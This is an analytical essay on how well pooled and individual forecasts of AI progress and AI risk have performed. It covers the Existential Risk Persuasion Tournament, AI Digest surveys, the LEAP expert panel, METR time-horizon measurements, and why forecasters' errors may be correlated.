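People can share all their evidence and still disagree if they began with different beliefs. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with identical beliefs cannot disagree if their rationality and current probabilities are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical starting beliefs problematic, and the people in the collaboration clearly did not start with identical beliefs.

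Suppose new evidence leads a sceptic at 0.1 percent and a concerned forecaster at 25 percent to multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten. The sceptic moves to 1 percent and the other to 77 percent, so the gap grows from 25 points to 76, even though they interpret the evidence in the same way. If the evidence instead leads them to divide their odds by ten, they move to 0.01 and 3.2 percent, and the gap shrinks to about 3 points. The gap in the tournament may have shrunk in a similar way. If reassuring news had led both groups to halve their initial odds, the gap would have fallen from 5.5 points to 2.8 without either group persuading the other, close to the 2.6 the organisers observed.

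The two groups also seem to have started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the observation that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The groups may differ in how they reason generally, but one commenter noted that the concerned group might trust such arguments only when they are about AI. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side.

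In the tournament, people who were more worried about AI were also more worried about pandemics and nuclear weapons. They may believe that civilisation is fragile in general, or they may expect powerful AI to make the other dangers worse.

The experts and superforecasters distrusted each other's expertise. Karger describes an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Each side had reasons for doubt. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two. The experts were volunteers, some of them from the effective altruism movement, and people who already fear AI may be more likely to specialise in its risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has since found the groups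 about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions, so neither group's accuracy gives the other a reason to defer.

The collaboration offers better evidence than these anecdotes. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The participants were evidently willing to learn from other people's opinions, but they may have given much more weight to those from their own side.

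Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that an embarrassing result will prove them wrong, as with questions that can't be scored soon. In support, they report that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and that these believers also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

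This fits the data, but the absence of scores cannot by itself cause such a disagreement. The two groups agreed on natural dangers, even though a forecast of extinction by asteroid can't be scored soon either. Researchers can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts from millions of years of evidence, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no historical frequency to start from and no early results to check their forecasts against. The finding about extreme forecasts is also compatible with sincere disagreement, since someone who expects AI progress to accelerate will differ from a sceptic far more about 2100 than about next year.

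Some of the apparent disagreement may come from how people handle small probabilities. The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. When it showed them the known probabilities of several rare events and asked again, their median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list.

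Superforecasters and experts have more practice with probabilities than the public, and Karger had not tried the experiment on them when he gave the interview. But if a list of examples can change the public's answer this much, the superforecasters' move from 0.5 to 0.38 percent may not mean much.

### Newcomers and experts in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a comparable debate between opposed groups of AI forecasters in 2025 or 2026. Karger concluded from the tournament that experts' time is better spent on repeated surveys than on four months of online discussion, since they had changed their first forecasts so little. The institute's LEAP panel now uses repeated surveys.

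A survey at a public event gives some idea of who does change their mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the responses of an audience at Harvard that March. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then raised questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions too. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

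| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their probability | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People who already knew the arguments moved least, which may help explain the results of the tournament and the collaboration, where many participants had spent years thinking about the subject. However, only two people in the expert row changed their answers, and there was no comparison group. One of the researchers gave the talk, and people who have just heard a talk may feel some pressure to agree with it. Like the students in Zurich, the audience also became more confident, but there is no evidence that it became more accurate.

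### Conformity within each side

On Estimize, users who saw other people's earnings forecasts moved about halfway to the consensus. In the collaboration, the concerned group moved a fifth of the way to the sceptics' forecasts over eight weeks, and the sceptics did not change theirs. Showing opposed groups each other's forecasts does not seem to make them herd, at least on a subject where they already hold firm views. An organiser can let them debate with little risk that the disagreement will disappear before anyone records it.

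For the same reason, a debate of this kind has little effect on the pooled forecast. In the earlier comparison of averaging rules, the collaboration's final medians pooled to 10.1 or 1.7 percent, depending on the rule. The initial medians would have given 12.6 or 1.8 percent, so the choice of rule changed the result far more than eight weeks of debate did. The participants did come to understand their disagreement better, and discovered that much of it was about when AI would become dangerous.

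Neither project rules out conformity among people on the same side. The superforecasters' forecasts of AI timelines converged during the tournament, and both groups in the collaboration expected to learn a lot from their peers' changes of mind. The institute thinks this is probably because people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, but they might also want to agree with their colleagues.

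Having participants make their first forecasts alone could not remove influence from before the project began. According to a comment that cites the full report, posted on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many of the experts may therefore have heard the same arguments, and one another's estimates, long before the project.

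## How pooled forecasts of AI progress have scored

In 2022, the tournament's participants answered shorter-term questions as well as questions about catastrophe. Their forecasts about catastrophe can't be scored yet, but by mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects including nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. The pooled forecasts did well overall but badly on AI, which advanced faster than either superforecasters or experts had expected.

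### The tournament's first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the median forecast scored about one standard deviation better than individual forecasts, which would place it ahead of roughly 84 percent of participants if individual scores follow a bell curve. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

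Simple formulas were harder to beat. After months of debate, the 169 participants individually did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the recent trend. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change formula, but it did not measurably beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both formulas. The participants might have beaten the formulas on a set of questions with more surprises.

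Some results on the AI questions were surprising. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
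| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have fixed this. An equal-weight average gives about 17 percent, and no weighted average could exceed the experts' 24.6 percent.

Pooling can still improve a forecaster's overall score without improving forecasts about AI. Suppose three people answer nine questions about rare events, none of which happen. On each question, two of them say 5 percent and the third carelessly says 40 percent, with each person being careless three times. The median is always 5 percent. On a tenth question, about an AI milestone that does happen, all three say 10 percent. Over the ten questions, the average individual has a Brier score of 0.131 and the median scores 0.083, so pooling removes more than a third of the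 error. All of that gain comes from the nine rare events, because the median scores 0.81 on the AI question, the same as each individual.

The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Participants also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they actually captured. Moving every technology forecast towards faster progress to correct for the errors on AI would have made the climate forecasts worse.

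The four misses on AI are also weaker evidence than they seem. If the four outcomes were unrelated, the experts' probabilities would imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But language models that improve at mathematics usually improve at exams and reading too, so a single misjudgment of the pace of progress could have caused all four misses. If the olympiad result guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be 8.6 percent by the experts' forecasts and 2.3 percent by the superforecasters', which would still make the forecasts look poor, but not absurd.

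### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

The institute also divided participants into four equal groups by their short-term accuracy and compared the groups' forecasts of risk by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-term risks, and no correlation was statistically significant.

A real relationship between skill and beliefs about risk could be hard to detect, because 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely. If lasting skill accounted for 40 percent of the variation in accuracy scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.19.

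The experts gave the actual AI outcomes 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and they were also more worried about AI risk. One could argue that their views of that risk therefore deserve more weight. However, people who expect fast progress will score well in any period of fast progress, whether they reasoned well or are just inclined to expect it, and four related questions are too few to tell which is true of the experts. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave 1 percent and the experts 9 percent.

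### The Hypermind contest

An earlier crowd had also underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt reports that they did poorly in the first year, when actual performance was far out in the upper tail of their forecasts.

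On MMLU, the best score in 2021 was 44 percent. The forecasters expected 57 percent by June 2022, and the result was 68. On MATH, the best system in 2021 scored about 7 percent, and the forecasters expected 52 percent by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time. A Google model scored 50.3 percent by June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast. Results on the other two benchmarks, which tested image and video recognition, were closer to what the forecasters expected.

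Hypermind's website may have made the forecasters look more confident than they were. A contestant commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* recalled that the site limited how wide a forecast could be, and thought a wider forecast might have covered the MMLU result, but very probably not the MATH result.

Steinhardt says that he and other experts had also expected slower progress. A year later, he published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, 86.4 percent, at the 66th. Both were well within the range he expected, so he seems to have learned from the first year. The tournament's participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, just after the jump on MATH, and still gave too little probability to further progress on both benchmarks.

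### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, enthusiasts were making much bolder forecasts. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes most of them as fairly junior people with some experience in AI, recruited largely through social media and a newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

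| Measure | Figure given to respondents at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
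| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | Under 0.5% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those in the tournament or the Hypermind contest. Two of the five were almost exactly right, one was too high, and two were too low, by 13 and 20 percentage points. The respondents greatly underestimated revenue and expected the public to become more concerned about technology than it did. They were a different group and were forecasting only a year ahead, so the comparison cannot show that AI forecasters in general had improved.

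The forecast on FrontierMath was also nearly perfect partly because of when the survey ran. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, with a reported FrontierMath score of about 24 percent. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), that was already higher than the median earlier respondent had expected by the end of 2025. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and would have been one of the survey's worst if the survey had closed then. The median after the announcement was about 10 points too high, and pooling both groups gave 40 percent.

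Respondents also had out-of-date information on the two measures they underestimated most. The starting figure of $4.7 billion for revenue used a number for OpenAI from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the higher starting figure and reduced the shortfall from $14.4 billion to $8.6 billion. On Cybench, AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35 percent, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent. Better starting figures would probably have made both forecasts more accurate, though still too low.

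AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of a rise to "medium" for cybersecurity, 65 percent to "medium" for acting autonomously, and 30 percent to "high" for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. On that count, the pooled forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent every time. But OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, and AI Digest said then that it would be unable to resolve the weapons question. Excluding that question improves the score to 0.14.

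Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Across the seven measures in the table, an average of 77 percent of the ranges contained it, from 58 percent for revenue to 87 percent for SWE-bench Verified. The average is close to 80 percent, but it is limited evidence of good calibration. Everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome, so the 906 ranges were tested against only seven outcomes.

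Even seven overstates the number of independent tests. Epoch AI points out that scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. If the surprises on the five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.6, they would count as only about 1.5 independent tests under the formula for correlated forecasters. In a year when models improved at the expected speed, forecasters would look skilled on all five.

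### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, which announced it in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey closed to new entries in late January, and the pooled forecasts have no final scores yet. *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026*, a Manifold prediction market on one of the survey's questions, will resolve using the data available on 31 December.

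Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who finished third in the 2025 survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their forecasts for that year had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. For 2026, Cotra expected METR's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate to reach about 24 hours by December. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the best model could manage tasks of about five hours when Cotra made this forecast, and that the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. By early March, Cotra considered 24 hours clearly too low.

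In August, Cotra reviewed ten other predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than expected. AI systems had achieved perfect scores at that year's mathematical olympiad. But progress on making short films and organising events was roughly as expected, and no AI had planned a wedding. Cotra warns that these milestones may exaggerate progress on messier work, because milestones that are easy to specify are also easier for AI to reach.

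The AI Futures Project's forecasters had a similar experience. Their *AI 2027* scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent, as they report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues found that AI's coding ability was improving faster than they had expected. These are the views of a few people, not pooled forecasts, but they show how quickly forecasters can go from overestimating progress to underestimating it. Forecasters who lowered their 2026 forecasts to correct for their 2025 overestimates would have missed by more.

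### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, could eventually provide a much longer record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and it weights the public's answers to represent the US population.

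Panelists answer a new set of questions each month and explain their reasoning. For most quantities, they give a central estimate and the values they think the outcome has a 25 and a 75 percent chance of falling below. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famous Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of experts gave more than 81 percent and another quarter less than 30. The forecasts of the four professions, however, differed little.

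Early results suggest that experts are still underestimating progress on AI benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

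The leap is less impressive than it sounds, because the set contained only 15 problems. The expected 14 percent amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader commented that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones. By this count, GPT-5.2 solved only two more than the earlier models had together. The forecast was still too low, but each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the benchmark gives only a rough measure of the error.

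In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's time horizon would be by the end of the year, this time at an 80 percent success rate. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the time horizon had risen by most of the amount that the experts expected over eight months.

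LEAP's forecasts of adoption will take longer to score. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours in 2030. The institute showed panelists a starting figure of 2 percent, from an early version of a research paper, but a later version implied about 4.1 percent. As with AI Digest's revenue question, the outdated figure may have lowered everyone's forecast. For now, the closest substitute for scored adoption forecasts is revenue forecasts, and even those from enthusiasts were far too low.

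Some outcomes are open to dispute. The institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with people's, and it has asked LEAP's members when AI will beat the superforecasters' score. It later announced that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable. Groups that forecast different questions at different times are hard to compare, and failing to find a difference does not show that they are equal.

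### The "rapid progress" figure

The best-known number from LEAP's first report was wrong in a way that affects how it should be scored. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, independently develops new cures for cancer and writes Pulitzer-worthy novels. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The experts' average was 23 percent for rapid and 28 percent for slow, leaving 49 percent for moderate.

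Murphy and colleagues originally presented the first figure as a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out this error in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard also objected that an early summary did not mention that the scenario only had to be the closest of the three, even if it did not fully come true. The institute accepted both criticisms and changed its report.

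The correction changes how the forecast should be scored in 2030. The average prediction was that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid". If 60 percent choose it, the prediction will have been 37 percentage points too low. If 23 percent do, it will have been exactly right, even though the rapid scenario lost. A reader relying on the original wording would also have scored the forecast poorly in the first case and well in the second, but would have wrongly based the score on whether the scenario happened.

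Murphy and colleagues had used the figure as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who have predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. That conclusion holds without the figure, because in spring 2026 the median expert's date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was still 2050.

### How the panel's expectations have moved

LEAP does not yet show directly how its members' dates for AGI have changed, because the question they answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 was about how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

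| Average expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages include only people who answered both times, so dropout cannot explain the changes, though it might explain those in the tournament. About 74 percent of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15 percent rose by more than one level and 11 percent fell by more than one. The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17, although nobody had organised a debate between them. Both groups had seen nine more months of AI progress, and the superforecasters, who had expected less progress, revised their forecasts more.

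On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress or a higher risk of harm from AI than the experts do. Their median date for AGI, again assuming it arrives this century, is 2047, three years before the experts'. They expect a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030 and the public by 2037. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the superforecasters give a median probability of 70 percent, and the experts 62 percent, that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

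In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress and less danger than the AI experts did. The two projects asked different people different questions, so the reversal does not show that particular superforecasters changed their minds. The eight-hour question should be one of the earlier tests of which group is closer, since METR's best reported figure doubled to about three hours while the panel was answering.

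## Why AI forecasters may be wrong together

Superforecasters, AI researchers and the public differ in training and in how much they worry about AI, yet their forecasts have mostly underestimated recent progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a small amount. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which many readers had dismissed as company hype, also underestimated progress.

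As the formula for correlated errors shows, adding forecasters does little to remove an error they share. They can share an error without copying one another if, for example, they learned from the same few people, relied on the same measurements or asked similar chatbots. People who expect AI to matter soon are also more likely to forecast its progress.

### Deference to a few people

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who quoted dates for advanced AI had worked them out themselves. The rest treated one another's dates as independent opinions, though most of what they knew came from perhaps the same ten people. Clarke feared that this would make them overconfident.

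A survey that Clarke advertised alongside this argument gives it some support. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss AI risk, ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were the respondent's own judgment and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The survey's organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions and arguments, so even these five people were not fully independent.

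The survey cannot show how much of the agreement about timelines came from deference. Anyone could answer it, and people with their own views may have been keener to. Respondents gave a ranking, so someone who put 90 percent of the weight on Cotra's opinion looks the same as someone who put 30 percent on it. People may also not know how much they defer. One LessWrong user wrote that even when they thought they had their own view, Cotra's date of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's estimate of five to seven years had largely shaped it.

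Deference can greatly reduce the value of a poll. Suppose six of ten people repeat one well-known forecaster's date, two repeat another's, and two work out their own. The poll then contains only four original forecasts, and one of them has 60 percent of the weight. If the four have independent errors of similar size, the poll's average is about as accurate as the average of 2.4 independent forecasts (1/(0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²)). Counting each original forecast once would raise that number to four.

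Deferring may still be sensible, since a careful forecaster's date is probably better than one's own quick guess. It does harm when an analyst counts the copied dates as new evidence. Clarke's post therefore recommends that people say how they reached a date, for example that they put their own numbers into someone else's model after half an hour's thought, or that they chose Cotra's date because she seemed to have thought about it most. An analyst could then group the copied dates before averaging.

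### METR's measurements as a common input

Forecasters who do work out their own dates often start from METR's time horizons. METR gives each AI system about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, and records how often it succeeds. It estimates how long each task takes a person, usually by timing skilled people who have completed it. It then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task:

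chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50 percent), and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in this calculation. An extra term had favoured small values of β, which made the fitted curves too flat (METR, 2026). The correction lowered the 50 percent time horizons of the strongest systems by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier systems less.

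Such a mistake could affect many forecasts at once. In an invented example, METR reports that the longest time horizon grew from 1.5 to 12 hours in a year, a doubling every four months, but the correct final figure is 9.6 hours, 20 percent lower. Forecasters who extend the reported trend will expect a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 30 months, while the correct trend reaches it in about 35. Their forecasts will all be five months too early, and so will the average. Errors that affect only the newest systems do more damage than errors that affect all systems equally, because they distort the growth rate. If METR had overstated every system's horizon by the same proportion, the growth rate would be right and the forecasts would be only about a month too early.

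Forecasters who disagree about much else use METR's time-horizon estimates. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. In early 2026, METR added longer tasks to its tests and removed some flawed ones, and its estimates then showed much faster progress. *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year and said this suggested a median of three years until AGI. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave the faster growth, which was partly due to the change in METR's tests, as one reason for moving Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

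METR acknowledges how uncertain the figures are. Understanding AI reports that METR's range for the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In its March analysis, METR also tried other reasonable ways of calculating recent systems' horizons.

| Change to the calculation | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a different success curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
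| Correct for noise in the human times | Down by about 30%, but possibly 0 to 60% | Up by about 20%, but possibly 0 to 50% |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Down by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others | Down for most recent systems |

Most of these changes lower the 50 percent horizon, so forecasters who rely on it may share an error in that direction. Several raise the 80 percent horizon, which LEAP uses. Averaging forecasts based on the two measures could therefore cancel some of the error, even though both come from the same tests. Averaging could not remove the uncertainty about which tasks METR happened to include. METR considers this the largest source of error, and it can double or halve the results.

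Forecasters can share these figures and still publish very different dates. METR (2026) points out that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move its date for automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The setting is how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and there is little data on it. An analyst who saw dates two decades apart might conclude that the forecasters had independent evidence, when they had only made different assumptions about the same trend.

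Some forecasters have tried to depend less on the time-horizon measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) wrote that it had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace human programmers. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. METR's tests are also running out of tasks that the best systems cannot do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

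### Who becomes a forecaster

Someone who expects human-level AI in 2100 has less reason to spend years forecasting it than someone who expects it in 2030. Specialists may therefore lean towards early dates even if they have never discussed their forecasts. The same can happen in a survey. If half of all researchers expect a milestone before 2040, and they are twice as likely to answer as those who expect it later, two-thirds of the answers will give a date before 2040. Inviting ten times as many researchers would make the result look more precise but would not reduce the bias.

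Organisers can check for this by offering a randomly chosen part of the sample much more money to answer. If the larger payment attracts more people and they forecast later dates, the ordinary survey's dates are probably earlier than the full sample would give.

The way organisers choose forecasters can also bias forecasts in the other direction. Superforecasters earned their title on short-term political questions, where expecting little change is often safest. This habit may have made their AI forecasts worse, which would fit Todd's finding that they underestimated progress most. The experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, many of them from the effective altruism movement, probably had different biases. Averaging forecasts might cancel some of these biases, but only if they run in opposite directions on the question being asked.

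An excess of AI enthusiasts among the forecasters does not explain the errors so far, because enthusiasm should have led them to predict progress that was too fast, and most predicted progress that was too slow. Even the enthusiasts in AI Digest's 2025 survey greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Longer-range forecasts could still overestimate progress, because someone who correctly predicts that next year's systems will be much better may still be wrong that they will soon replace every office worker.

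### Language models as shared advisers

Forecasters increasingly share another source, the language models behind chatbots. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three of these models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) to estimate the chance of "yes" on 568 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula for correlated forecasters, three models with that average correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

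This figure may overstate how alike the models are. Spiro counted "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 and subtracted the outcome from each forecast, so the models' errors on a question all include the same outcome. If half the outcomes were "yes", two forecasters who knew nothing and whose forecasts varied independently around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors with a correlation of 0.86. Both would be too low whenever the answer was "yes" and too high whenever it was "no". The correlation is still the right one for calculating how much averaging helps, because averaging can't remove the error that comes from unpredictable outcomes. But it doesn't separate that error from mistakes the models share.

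Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on people. A fair comparison would apply the same calculation to individual Metaculus users on the same 568 questions.

All three models gave "yes" too much probability, by an average of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Averaging their forecasts would still leave them 11 points too high. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, since the questions dated back to 2019. But the mean correlation barely changed when Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models had given the correct answer a probability near 100%.

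A group that consults the models may not gain much by using several instead of one. Suppose each person in a very large group averages their own evidence with a model's forecast. The personal errors are independent and cancel out, and each model's error has a variance of 1. If everyone uses the same model, the group's average has an error variance of 0.25. This falls to 0.21 if the group divides equally among three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, and would fall to 0.08 if the three models' errors were independent. The model has the same effect as the public report that ten forecasters shared in the earlier example, and the group can reduce the shared error only by giving the model less weight.

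It is unclear whether people's forecasts have already moved towards those of AI models. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models', but they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for this Spiro found no significant influence (p = 0.36). The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also compared the last forecasts before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when probably few people were using chatbots to forecast and the models in the study did not yet exist. It is therefore weak evidence about forecasters in 2026.

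Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from people. Before ChatGPT, Metaculus users had overestimated the probability of "yes" on technology questions by 25 points, almost exactly as much as the models did. There were only 16 such questions, so the similarity could be a coincidence. If it isn't, a forecaster who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may get one with the same bias as their own.

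### The revisions of November 2026

Within two weeks in November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI much earlier, mainly because of a report on AI research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

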